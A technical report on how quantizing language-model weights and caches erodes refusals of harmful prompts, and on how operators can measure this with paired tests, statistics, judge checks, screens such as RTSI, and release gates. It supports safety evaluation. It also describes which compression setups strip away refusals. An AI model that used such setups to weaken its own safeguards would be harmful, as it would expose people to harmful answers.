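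With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 10.0%, with 465 refusals lost and 2 gained. McNemar's test gives a $\chi^2$ of about 459, but the collapse is already clear from the two totals.

A rising refusal rate can also hide prompts that the model used to refuse and now answers. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.6% of HarmBench prompts, up from 65.3%, but it answered 25 of the 209 prompts that its baseline had refused. Some of the new refusals may have been broken text, and labeling unusable answers separately would show how many.

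### Measuring noise with a second baseline run

Some labels would change even if the operator changed nothing, because rounding differs between batches and software versions and the judge makes mistakes. A repeat run of the baseline shows how many. If the repeat loses 5 refusals and the candidate loses 50, compression probably caused most of the candidate's losses. If the repeat loses 40, the candidate's 50 are little evidence that compression had an effect.

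The repeat run has to vary whatever will vary on the real server. Two greedy runs on an idle machine may match word for word even if runs on a busy one would differ. Xu and colleagues reran eight configurations with three random seeds and got identical outputs each time, but greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so their test could hardly have found any noise. The table for that test also lists no lost refusals for Mistral-7B at 3 bits, while the main results for the same prompt set show a loss of 23.1%. The two results probably come from different runs or labels.

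The paper also contains accidental repeats that are more informative. Four of its tables give an AdvBench flip rate for Mistral-Small-24B with a 2-bit per-token cache and no system prompt: 41.6%, 46.2%, 47.1% and 50.0%. The highest and lowest differ by 43 prompts. For Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, repeated figures differ by only one prompt. Xu and colleagues don't explain the spread for Mistral-Small, but it suggests that noise measured on one configuration may not apply to another. If a decision depends on a few percentage points, the operator should repeat the candidate run too.

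Using a baseline from an earlier software session adds another error. Qwen-2.5-7B's IFEval score shifted between sessions, so Xu and colleagues got two results for the same 7-bit cache. With that cache, the model failed 59.6% of the prompts that the older baseline had passed and 56.4% of those that the baseline from the same session had passed.

No one has published a repeat of the Mistral-7B baseline on AdvBench. The 8-bit run is the closest substitute, since its perplexity matched the baseline's to two decimal places. It lost 9 refusals, so most of the 50 lost at 4 bits probably aren't run-to-run noise, although judge errors could account for some.

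If the real server samples at a higher temperature, the operator should send each prompt several times to both configurations and compare how often each configuration refuses it. With only one sample per prompt, many labels would change by chance.

### How many prompts to use

The number that limits the test is the number of baseline refusals, because only those prompts can reveal a lost refusal. If $k$ of $n$ baseline refusals flip, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true flip rate:

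$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

For a 95% interval, $z$ is 1.96. When there are no flips, the upper limit simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which is still well above zero for a small test:

| Baseline refusals | Upper limit with no flips | Interval when about 5% flip | Chance of seeing no flips if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.1% | 0.9–23.6% (1 flip) | 36% |
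| 99 | 3.7% | 2.2–11.3% (5 flips) | 0.6% |
| 484 | 0.8% | 3.4–7.3% (24 flips) | practically none |

A clean result on 20 refused prompts therefore does not rule out a loss as large as Mistral-7B's. The 99 in the middle row is the number of refusals in the vLLM test of FP8 caches, and 484 is the number of AdvBench prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused at 16 bits.

An operator needs 189 baseline refusals with no flips to bring the upper limit down to 2%. Mistral-7B refuses 63.1% of AdvBench, so about 300 of those prompts would be enough. It refuses only 35.6% of HarmBench, so reaching the same limit would take about 530 HarmBench prompts, more than the 320 in the set Xu and colleagues used.

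Percentages for small categories need particular caution. On the 63 prompts that the team wrote, Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache lost 1 of 13 refusals of direct harmful requests (7.7%), 3 of 17 for private data (17.6%) and 3 of 8 for jailbreaks (37.5%). These counts are too small to rank the categories clearly. The interval for jailbreaks runs from 14% to 69%.

The intervals that Xu and colleagues publish match Wilson's formula, but the formula in the paper's appendix is for the closely related Agresti–Coull interval, so using it will not reproduce these intervals. With no flips among 20 refusals, Agresti–Coull gives an upper limit of 19% instead of 16%.

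A Wilson interval accounts only for random variation in which prompts are sampled, and it assumes the prompts are independent. AdvBench contains many near-repeats, including several requests for bomb-making instructions in slightly different words, so its 520 prompts carry less information than 520 unrelated ones. The interval also doesn't account for errors by the judge.

### Checking the judge

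In the cache study, WildGuard agreed with human labels on 94% of 200 answers and made 12 errors, 6 in each direction. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 95%, so WildGuard was about as reliable as a single person. A second classifier, Llama-Guard-3, agreed with WildGuard on 93% of another 200 answers.

That accuracy is good for estimating a refusal rate, where the two kinds of error partly cancel. It is less adequate for counting flips, because a mistake on either answer in a pair can create a false flip. In the human sample, WildGuard mislabelled 4.5% of true refusals and 8.8% of true compliance. If it made errors at those rates on Mistral-7B's answers, independently for the baseline and the candidate, its labels would show about 30 lost refusals and 30 gained ones even if no answer had really changed.

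That estimate is probably too pessimistic. A judge tends to make the same mistake on two similar answers, which creates no flip, and the 8-bit run produced only 9 and 10 changes in total. The human sample also included badly damaged configurations, whose answers may be harder to label. But answers differ more at 4 bits than at 8, so judge errors could account for a noticeable part of the 50 losses and 44 gains.

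Xu and colleagues report that human labels barely change the result, with the flip rate for Mistral-7B moving from 15.2% to 15.5%. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the human labels seem to have replaced WildGuard's only for the sampled answers, leaving most labels unchanged. The annotators labelled only 200 answers across four models, while the new rate is consistent with 51 flips among all 328 baseline refusals.

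The best remedy is to read every pair that changed. For Mistral-7B, that means 94 pairs, or about an hour and a half at a minute each. This can matter a lot, since only 17 of 63 apparent changes were real in Kadadekar's hand check of batching. The reader should also check a random sample of unchanged pairs, because the judge can miss real flips.

A second automatic judge helps less, since two language models can share a blind spot. The two judges in Kadadekar's weight study, Gemma 3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed on 89.9% of answers overall, but agreement varied by task:

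| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Social bias questions (BBQ) | 98.0% |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 86.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 73.8% |

On refusals, Claude was stricter mainly about answers that give harmful help along with a disclaimer. An operator needs a rule for these answers before labelling starts. Xu and colleagues told their annotators to count any usable harmful help as compliance, even after a warning. This is a sensible default because a warning doesn't make the help less useful.

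Kadadekar's search for stock phrases is a poor substitute for either kind of judge. For Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, the refusal rate it measured differed from the judge model's by 65 percentage points. Compression can change how a model words its refusals, so the error may differ between the baseline and the candidate and not cancel out when they are compared.

### Choosing the prompts

AdvBench, HarmBench and XSTest are all public and easy to run. The refusal rates below are for the eleven uncompressed models that Xu and colleagues tested:

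| Prompt set | Prompts | Share refused at 16 bits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful | 63–99% | Blunt, repetitive requests |
| HarmBench, direct requests | 320 harmful | 36–73% | Fewer refusals to lose |
| XSTest, unsafe half | 200 harmful | 77–98% | Missed most of Mistral-7B's losses at 4 bits |
| XSTest, safe half | 250 harmless | 2–17% | Measures only over-refusal |

AdvBench provides the most baseline refusals, and nine of the eleven models refused more than 90% of its requests. But many of these requests are so plainly harmful that a model may keep refusing them after it has started to answer subtler ones. Developers have also had access to AdvBench since 2023 and may have trained on it, in which case their models would refuse its exact wording more reliably than a new request with the same aim. At 4 bits, nearly every model had a higher flip rate on HarmBench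 than on AdvBench, which fits these concerns.

A reasonable default is to run all three sets and report them separately. Pooling them would let AdvBench dominate, since it has the most prompts and the highest refusal rates. Operators should also add requests from their own field, because a medical or banking service will receive harmful requests that no general set covers. These models date from 2023 to 2025, so an operator with a newer model should measure its baseline first. If the model easily refuses every AdvBench prompt, the set can still detect a collapse but may miss smaller losses.

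All three sets consist of single messages in English. Kadadekar's safety prompts for the weight study have the same limits, and the paper also lists privacy leaks and prompt extraction (getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions) as untested.

Xu and colleagues' twelve scripted exchanges are a useful template for testing conversations. They script the assistant's earlier replies as well as the user's messages, so both configurations receive the same history and differ only in the final answer. If each model generated its own earlier replies, the conversations would diverge and the final answers would no longer form a pair. However, a model may behave differently after replies it would not have generated.

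Twelve exchanges are far too few for a verdict, though. Xu and colleagues call Mistral-7B "fully robust", and it kept all 6 of its baseline refusals, but the Wilson upper limit on its flip rate is still 39%. An operator whose users hold long conversations should write at least several dozen such scripts.

For other languages, the operator can translate part of the prompt set and have a fluent speaker check the translations and a sample of the judge's labels, since a judge that works well in English may be less accurate in a language such as Thai.

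Tool use needs a different label, because an agent can write a refusal and still send the email it was asked to send, or comply without writing anything harmful. Neither author's prompt sets give the model any tools. An operator who serves agents should replace the tools with harmless stand-ins, record the actions each configuration attempts, and compare those actions in pairs.

### What the test costs

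Kadadekar's compute records give a rough basis for an estimate. The weight study generated 48,603 safety answers in about 35 GPU-hours and labelled 21,096 of them in about 15 GPU-hours. Both tasks ran at roughly 1,400 answers per GPU-hour. The 7-billion-parameter models ran on a rented GPU at $0.77 an hour, and the smaller ones ran on a laptop.

AdvBench, HarmBench and XSTest together have 1,290 prompts. Two baseline runs and one candidate run make 3,870 answers:

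| Item | Amount | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers | 2.8 GPU-hours | $2.15 |
| Labelling with a local judge | 2.8 GPU-hours | $2.15 |
| Optional second judge through a paid service | 3,870 labels | $8.40 |
| Reading 100 changed pairs | 1.7 hours | a person's time |

The second judge's price is based on Kadadekar's rate of about $25 for 11,470 labels. The generation estimate is probably low for a 7-billion-parameter model, because most of Kadadekar's models were smaller. Xu and colleagues needed 1.5 hours for the 541 IFEval prompts at 16 bits. At that pace, generation would take about 11 GPU-hours and cost around $8. Models that need several GPUs cost much more. Xu and colleagues, for example, ran their 72-billion-parameter model on eight AMD accelerators.

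For small models, human time is the largest expense. Each additional candidate tested in the same software session can reuse the two baseline runs, so it adds only 1,290 answers.

Several shortcuts can reduce the work:

- Skip the judge when the two answers are identical. This saves almost all the labelling for the repeated baseline, but much less for a compressed candidate, because even 8-bit weights change the wording of most answers.
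- Stop early when the result is bad. If the true flip rate is 90%, the first 20 baseline refusals will make that obvious. Stopping early to approve a configuration isn't safe, since no flips among 20 leaves the upper limit at 16%.
- Use more borderline prompts. When Kadadekar repeated the batching test on a subset chosen to be more sensitive, automatic scoring found changes in 1.68% of safety labels, compared with 0.51% in the full test. The repeat used less than a quarter as many answers.

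An operator could find borderline prompts by sampling the baseline several times on each request and keeping the requests it refuses only some of the time. The flip rate on these prompts would overstate the loss on ordinary harmful requests, so it is useful for comparing candidates but not for estimating how many refusals a server will lose. Prompts that are borderline for one model may not be for another, so the operator would need to choose them again for each model.

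## Screens that decide which configurations to test first

An operator with six models and eight formats has 48 configurations, and reading the changed answers in a full paired test can take more than an hour for each one. A quick screen could help the operator choose which to test first. A false alarm only wastes some testing, but a miss matters much more if the operator skips the full test for configurations that look safe, because a configuration that refuses less can then reach users.

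### The Refusal Template Stability Index

The most direct attempt at such a screen is the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), which Kadadekar built from the study of 51 weight configurations. It scores how far the wording of a model's refusals has drifted from the baseline. Many models open nearly every refusal the same way, and in that study the configurations that refused less often tended to use more varied openings.

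RTSI uses four features:

- Dominant-prefix share: the share of refusals that start with the most common opening.
- Unique-prefix rate: the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals.
- Prefix entropy: how mixed the openings are, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Refusal length: the average number of tokens in a refusal.

For each feature $i$, Kadadekar takes the change from the baseline, $\Delta f_i$, and ignores its sign. The smallest change among all the compressed configurations in the study becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. A weighted sum of the four results gives the score:

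$$\phi_i = \frac{|\Delta f_i|-\min|\Delta f_i|}{\max|\Delta f_i|-\min|\Delta f_i|}, \qquad \mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each feature's weight is proportional to the absolute value of its correlation with lost refusals, which was 0.78 for the unique-prefix rate, 0.66 for length and 0.56 for the dominant-prefix share. A score below 0.10 means low risk, 0.40 or more means high risk, and any other score means moderate risk.

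Here is an example in which every number is invented, including the weights. The smallest change in the study is zero for each feature.

| Feature | Baseline | Candidate | Change | Largest change in study | Normalized | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-prefix share | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.066 |
| Unique-prefix rate | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
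| Prefix entropy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.058 |
| Refusal length | 40 | 52 | 12 | 80 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.038 |

The score is 0.22, a moderate risk, so this candidate would go to full testing.

The normalization makes each configuration's score depend on the others. Suppose the operator adds one broken checkpoint whose changes are three times the previous maximum on every feature, then recalibrates. The candidate's score falls to 0.07, which counts as low risk, although its answers have not changed.

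The score is also a poor measure of severity. Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ weights had the largest drop in refusals of any configuration in the matrix, 68 points by the keyword count. The share of its most common opening fell by 33.5 points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens. It still scored only 0.43, barely in the high-risk band.

### How well RTSI sorted the matrix

Ten of the 45 compressed configurations count as dangerous here, namely the nine hidden-danger rows and the near miss. Kadadekar compared RTSI with simpler screens, setting each one to leave about the same number of configurations in the low-risk group:

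| Screen | Dangerous configurations sent to full testing | Configurations left as low risk |
|---|---|---|
| RTSI | 10 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Change in unique-prefix rate | 9 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Change in refusal rate | 8 of 10 | 22 of 45 |
| Change in dominant-prefix share | 7 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Change in prefix entropy | 6 of 10 | 23 of 45 |

The full index adds three features to its best single feature but beats it by only one configuration, Mistral 7B at Q2_K, which is the near miss.

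The result for the plain refusal rate is odd because a configuration counts as dangerous only if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. A rule that flagged every such fall would catch all ten dangerous configurations. The screen in the table may have used a different refusal count, or it may have ranked rises alongside falls. Either way, this result is weak evidence that wording predicts lost refusals better than counting refusals does.

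Kadadekar also ran a leave-one-out check, which removes one configuration, refits the weights and ranges on the other 44, and scores the one removed. The totals stayed the same. But the features and cutoffs came from the full matrix, and when one Llama configuration was left out, the others from the same model stayed in. Leaving out a whole model at a time would be a harder and more useful test.

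With ten catches out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval for the true catch rate has a lower bound of 72%. That bound is probably too high, because the ten configurations come from only five models.

### Comparing RTSI with the format name

All 11 AWQ and GPTQ configurations scored above 0.10, so the operator would have had to test every one of them. The saving comes entirely from the 34 compressed GGUF files, of which RTSI left 23 in the low-risk group. Breaking down Kadadekar's results by format shows a much cheaper way to get nearly the same saving:

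| Format | Configurations | Dangerous | Largest change in judge-measured refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

Testing every Q3_K_S, Q2_K, AWQ and GPTQ file, and no others, would also have caught all ten. An operator can apply that rule without collecting answers from any model, and it leaves 22 configurations untested instead of 23. Both the rule and RTSI have the benefit of hindsight. The rule also may not carry over to other software, since other studies found AWQ mostly harmless.

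RTSI's success is also partly circular. The keyword count that defines the dangerous configurations can miss a reworded refusal, and RTSI can record the same harmless rewording as drift. This matters most for the GGUF files, which account for the whole saving. By the judge-based figures in Banterhearts' report on the same data, none of the three GGUF files that RTSI caught lost as much as 10 points.

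The problem is more serious when a model stops refusing altogether, because there is then no refusal wording to measure. Kadadekar ran the feature extractor on public jailbreak answers from two different models, one of which refused 79 of 100 prompts and the other none. The score was 0.0, or low risk, with all four features flagged as missing. Kadadekar correctly treats this as insufficient data, but an operator who read only the score would approve a model that refused nothing. Any screen based on wording should send a configuration with few or no refusals straight to full testing.

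Nobody seems to have tested RTSI on independent data. Kadadekar looked for a public set of complete refusals from several compressed versions of one model and found none. Under the reporting instructions, operators should set new weights and ranges when the judge family changes, the models reach 13 billion parameters or more, or the prompts have several turns or aren't in English. Recalibrating requires direct refusal tests on a range of configurations, including some that fail. These tests use up much of the effort saved by screening unless many more configurations follow.

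### Divergence from the baseline's predictions

Another approach is to compare the two models' predictions on the same text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the baseline gives token $v$ the probability $p_t(v)$ at position $t$, and the candidate gives it $q_t(v)$, the average over $T$ positions is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

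The KL divergence between the original and quantized models' predictions is never negative at any position, so changes at different positions can't cancel. It is zero only when the predictions are identical. In perplexity, a token that becomes more likely can offset one that becomes less likely.

Operators who use llama.cpp already have the tool. According to llama.cpp's *Perplexity* page, the program first records the 16-bit model's predictions, then compares the quantized model with them. It also reports how often the two models agree on the most likely token. For Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia articles, the page gives these results:

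| Format | Perplexity ratio | KL divergence | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 1.0004 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| Q6_K | 1.003 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 1.028 | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| Q2_K | 1.565 | 0.445 | 71.1% |

At Q4_K_M, perplexity rose by less than 3%, but the most likely token changed at about one position in twelve. Token agreement is more sensitive than perplexity, although most of the token changes are probably unrelated to refusals.

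Comparing KL values from different reports can mislead. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. When two copies came from different models and were measured on different texts, the copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL in about 11% of pairs. It had the lower total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, in about 1% of pairs. For copies of the same model measured on the same text, KL almost always ranked them correctly. Felicio advises anyone who can run both models to count the changed tokens directly, since this takes no more work.

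But a count of changes doesn't show whether they made the model better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared KL with benchmark scores for 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions, those with higher KL tended to score lower, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the baseline, which operators are most likely to choose, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was significant. Perplexity and token agreement predicted scores no better. In that group, KL was still correlated with how many answers changed between right and wrong, especially for Qwen, but it did little to predict whether the changes were for better or worse.

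This weakness may matter less for refusals than for accuracy. A signal that tracked the total number of changes would have flagged Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache for full testing, even though its refusal rate barely moved. It is unknown whether KL would track those changes. Neither study used harmful prompts, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested divergence as a predictor of lost refusals.

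The most closely related evidence is discouraging. Kaya measured likelihood, bits per weight and movement along an internal direction linked to refusal, and concluded that "nothing we measured predicts which builds shift".

### First-token changes on harmful prompts

Refusals often depend on the first few words, so an operator could skip the rest of the answer. Choose a set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens that usually open a refusal, send a harmful prompt $x$, and add up their probabilities at the first position:

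$$R(x) = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}} p(t \mid x)$$

A large drop in the average of $R$ from baseline to candidate would be a reason to test that candidate early. The method needs one pass through the model per prompt and no judge. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes this sum as an efficient way to estimate how likely a model is to refuse.

The first token of a response can be a strong sign of whether the model will refuse. In *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. But "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to help", and a model can start with a warning and then comply. Similarly, when Kaya supplied the opening of a compliant answer to 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B, the model often continued with something like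 a refusal before it began to help.

First-token probabilities could also show which prompts are fragile. Kaya summarizes a 2026 workshop paper by Razan and Shivam that compared random noise with real 4-bit rounding error. The refusals that failed were those the full-precision model had given by the smallest margins, and more failed than the noise model predicted. *QuantiBias* similarly argues that models refuse openly harmful requests by a wide margin and so keep refusing them after compression. If so, blunt prompts would make a weak screen, and an operator should include requests on which the baseline's first-token probabilities are close.

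*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) supports the idea that close decisions flip first, at least for reward models, which score answers during training. Between 88.9% and 100% of flips occurred where the baseline's margin was less than twice the model's own quantization noise. The rule worked less well for chat models acting as judges. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5 3B judge, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

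None of this shows that a drop in $R$ identifies dangerous configurations. Kadadekar tested a related signal, the change in first-token entropy, and found that it did not separate dangerous configurations from harmless ones. But entropy doesn't show which tokens became more likely, so testing refusal-token probabilities directly could still work better.

### Perplexity on refusal text

An operator could also measure the candidate's perplexity on harmful requests followed by the baseline's refusals, instead of on the usual text. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried this as a screen for quantized models. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) comes closest, using the perplexity of safety training answers to predict how well a model keeps its safety behaviour after later fine-tuning. The overall correlation was only 0.28, and the paper recommends perplexity as a lightweight screening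 measure, not a replacement for direct safety tests.

The averaging in perplexity is a problem even with the right text. Suppose a refusal has 50 tokens, and compression lowers the probability of its first token from 0.95 to 0.40 but leaves the other 49 unchanged. The perplexity of the whole refusal rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.40}\right)^{1/50} \approx 1.017$$

The model is now more likely to open with something other than a refusal, but perplexity rises by only 1.7%, which looks harmless. The remaining words hide the change because they are easy to predict once the refusal has begun. Scoring only the first few tokens would avoid most of this problem, but would be nearly the same as the first-token check.

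### A small judged sample

RTSI and the other signals are useful only if they cost less than measuring refusals. RTSI costs only slightly less, because it still needs complete answers to harmful prompts and saves mainly the judging. Kadadekar used 100 prompts per configuration. At the judging speed in that study, a local judge could label those 100 answers in about four minutes for less than 10 cents of GPU time, and all 45 configurations for about $2.50.

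For small models, a short version of the paired test is usually the better screen. If a configuration loses 10% of its refusals, a sample of 100 prompts that the baseline refused has a 98% chance of showing at least five flips. Judge errors will add a few false flips, so the counts are good enough to decide which configurations get the full test first, but not to approve any of them.

The balance could change for models with 70 billion parameters or more, where generating the answers takes a lot of compute. The first-token check avoids almost all of that compute, so it is the signal most worth testing against real refusal counts.

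## Fitting the checks into a release

Suppose an operator serves Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B as chat models. To save memory, the operator wants to compress the weights to 4-bit AWQ, the cache to 4-bit integers, or both. Three models, two weight formats (16-bit and AWQ) and two cache formats (16-bit and 4-bit) make twelve configurations. Three are the 16-bit baselines, which leaves nine to approve or reject.

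Published results for all three models give a rough idea of what this operator would find. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones could give quite different results.

### Twelve configurations

The operator first fixes the software version, system prompt and test prompts, and writes down what will block a release. The limits below are examples, not industry standards.

| Check | Blocks release if |
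|---|---|
| AdvBench, HarmBench and the unsafe half of XSTest | The configuration loses more than 5% of the baseline's refusals on any of them |
| A short list of the gravest requests | A person confirms even one lost refusal |
| Harmless half of XSTest | The refusal rate rises by more than 5 points |
| Perplexity | It rises by more than 15% |
| Accuracy on IFEval and the operator's own tasks | It falls by more than 2 points |

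The perplexity limit is loose because its job here is to catch broken models. The tests then run in this order:

1. Run each baseline twice on the 1,290 prompts of AdvBench, HarmBench and XSTest, and once on the quality tests.
2. Screen the six configurations that compress only the weights or only the cache. Each gets a perplexity run and 100 harmful prompts that its baseline refused. Reject any that exceeds the perplexity limit or loses 20 or more refusals.
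3. Give the rest the full paired test and the quality tests.
4. Test a configuration that compresses both only if each change passed alone.

| Model | Neither compressed | 4-bit weights | 4-bit cache | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Baseline | Full test | Rejected at the screen | Not run |
| Mistral-7B | Baseline | Full test | Rejected after the full test | Not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Baseline | Full test | Full test, borderline | Tested last, if the other two pass |

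The cache results here assume that the server behaves like Xu and colleagues' simulated rounding. Qwen fails both the perplexity and refusal checks within minutes. The operator could try keeping the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits, which cut Qwen's loss to 1.9% in Xu and colleagues' tests. That is a new configuration, so it has to start again at step 2.

Xu and colleagues also propose a procedure for choosing such a repair, which they present in their ICML abstract as an audit for deployments. It looks for the layer where compression costs the model the most refusals, then measures how many of them return when each channel in that layer gets its own scale. If most return, finer scales are a promising repair. The procedure takes about 35 GPU-minutes per model, and its main measurement can rely on as few as 20 prompts, which may be enough to choose a repair but not to approve a release.

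Mistral-7B would lose about 15 of the 100 refusals in the screen, go on to the full test and fail there, even though its perplexity stays well within the limit. The decision could change if the real service uses a safety system prompt, which prevented nearly all of this loss.

Llama loses 0.8% of its refusals on AdvBench and 2.1% on XSTest, but 5.3% on HarmBench. The HarmBench loss is 11 of 209 refusals, one more than the limit allows. Its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 9.2%, so the true loss could be above or below the limit. The operator should read the 11 pairs, compare the count with the repeated baseline, and add more prompts of the same kind.

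The three configurations with AWQ weights would probably pass. In the studies that tested AWQ on these models in matched conditions, safety scores worsened by less than 4 points. But these net changes don't show how many individual refusals flipped.

If one change fails its safety test, the operator can rule out the combined configuration without testing it. Two rounding errors could in principle offset each other, but skipping the test only gives up some possible memory savings. It is dangerous to skip the combined test because each change passed alone. The two can still fail together, since one may weaken a refusal enough for the other to break it.

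### What the sequence costs

| Stage | Answers | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three baselines, run twice | 7,740 | 11–27 |
| Screening six configurations | 600 | 1–2 |
| Full test of the five that remain | 5,950 | 9–21 |
| Llama with both compressed | 1,290 | 2–5 |
| Total | 15,580 | 22–54 |

The lower figures assume the models generate about 1,400 answers per GPU-hour, as in Kadadekar's weight study. The higher figures assume about 360 per hour, the rate implied by Xu and colleagues' IFEval run. Both include labelling at 1,400 answers per hour, and the full tests reuse the 100 answers from the screen. Nine IFEval runs would add about 13.5 GPU-hours. At $0.77 an hour, the total cost is at most about $52. The work would take nearly three days on one GPU, or about one day on three.

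Running the full refusal test on all nine compressed configurations would cost only about $10 more, so for models this small the screen mainly saves reading time. Qwen's compressed cache alone would produce 467 changed pairs on AdvBench, which would take nearly eight hours to read at a minute each, and a reviewer can tell that the configuration is broken without reading them.

### Safety and quality checks in parallel

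A team might check quality first and skip the safety test for any configuration that passes. In Kadadekar's matrix of weight configurations, a quality gate that allowed a 2-point drop in BERTScore would have passed all nine hidden-danger configurations. Kadadekar's definition of hidden danger guarantees that they pass, so the finding is that there were nine of them. A gate that allowed a 5-point drop would also have passed the near miss, Mistral 7B at Q2_K.

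Kadadekar's procedure, which adds direct safety tests and a cross-check with the judge, rejected 14 of the 45 compressed configurations. One used Q4_K_M, a quantization level with no hidden-danger cases. Some of the safety losses in that matrix may come from a change of serving software, but the argument about gates still holds because a release can include new serving software as well as a new checkpoint, and a quality check would miss a safety loss from either.

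Running the quality test first is harmless unless a good score becomes a reason to skip the safety test. If a configuration must pass both tests, the same ones pass in either order, and rejecting broken models early saves work. Running both tests at once makes the safety test harder to skip, especially near a deadline, when the team already has a fast model with good quality scores. It also gives the operator both results when deciding on a repair.

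The screen in step 2 avoids the problem because it can reject a configuration but never approve one.

### Setting the limit on lost refusals

A limit on lost refusals is useless if it is below the noise between runs. If rerunning the baseline loses 2% of its refusals, a limit of 1% will reject almost everything, including an unchanged server.

Above that level, the choice is partly a value judgment, and the published cutoffs offer only rough guidance. Xu and colleagues place a 4.8% loss on AdvBench in the "safe" regime and a 5.4% loss in the "partial" one, which fits a boundary at 5%. Kadadekar's 10-point cutoff sorts configurations for research and would be loose as a release limit. If a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests falls by 10 points, the share it answers rises from 1% to 11%. For Mistral-7B, which already answers 37% of AdvBench requests, the same fall increases harmful answers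 by only about a quarter. An operator should therefore work out how many extra harmful answers a limit allows before adopting it.

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and the baseline refuses 95% of the harmful ones. Losing 5% of those refusals adds about 48 harmful answers a day, unless the quantized model also refuses some harmful requests that the baseline answered. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers contain, so the example has a separate rule for the most serious requests.

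A limit that is too loose mostly harms outsiders, such as the person who receives a phishing email the model helped write. They don't share in the savings and have no say in the limit. If the limit is too strict, the operator pays for more hardware and may pass the cost on to customers. For very long conversations, wrongly rejecting a 4-bit cache could nearly quadruple the hardware bill, because each GPU would hold about three conversations instead of eleven. A strict limit could also backfire if the operator switches to a smaller model that refuses less.

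The people who choose the limit usually save money if it is loose, so they should set it before seeing any results. Someone outside the serving team should sign off on exceptions.

### Monitoring and rollback after release

Even a careful release process can miss a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a process with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and small "canary" groups that receive a change first. Three bugs still reached users of its Claude models in August 2025:

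- A routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests on August 5 and 16% in the worst hour on August 31, after a routine load-balancing change. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.
- A misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, among other errors. It began on August 25, and Anthropic rolled it back on September 2.
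- A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely token, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations. It surfaced after engineers fixed a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Anthropic rolled the change back for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12.

None of these bugs involved a deliberate change to a compressed format, and Anthropic published no refusal figures, so we can't tell from its report whether Claude refused less often. But the report is good evidence that a serving change can pass internal tests and still damage answers for days or weeks. Anthropic attributes the delay in finding the bugs partly to noisy evaluations and partly to having no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. An operator can make that connection easier by recording which configuration produced each answer.

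Detection can be faster. According to a status notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours before Anthropic rolled back its inference software for that model.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a later case, involving a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic released the instruction on April 16, 2026, after several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every system prompt change to Claude Code. It also promises a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that could make the model less capable. The account covers coding quality but not refusals.

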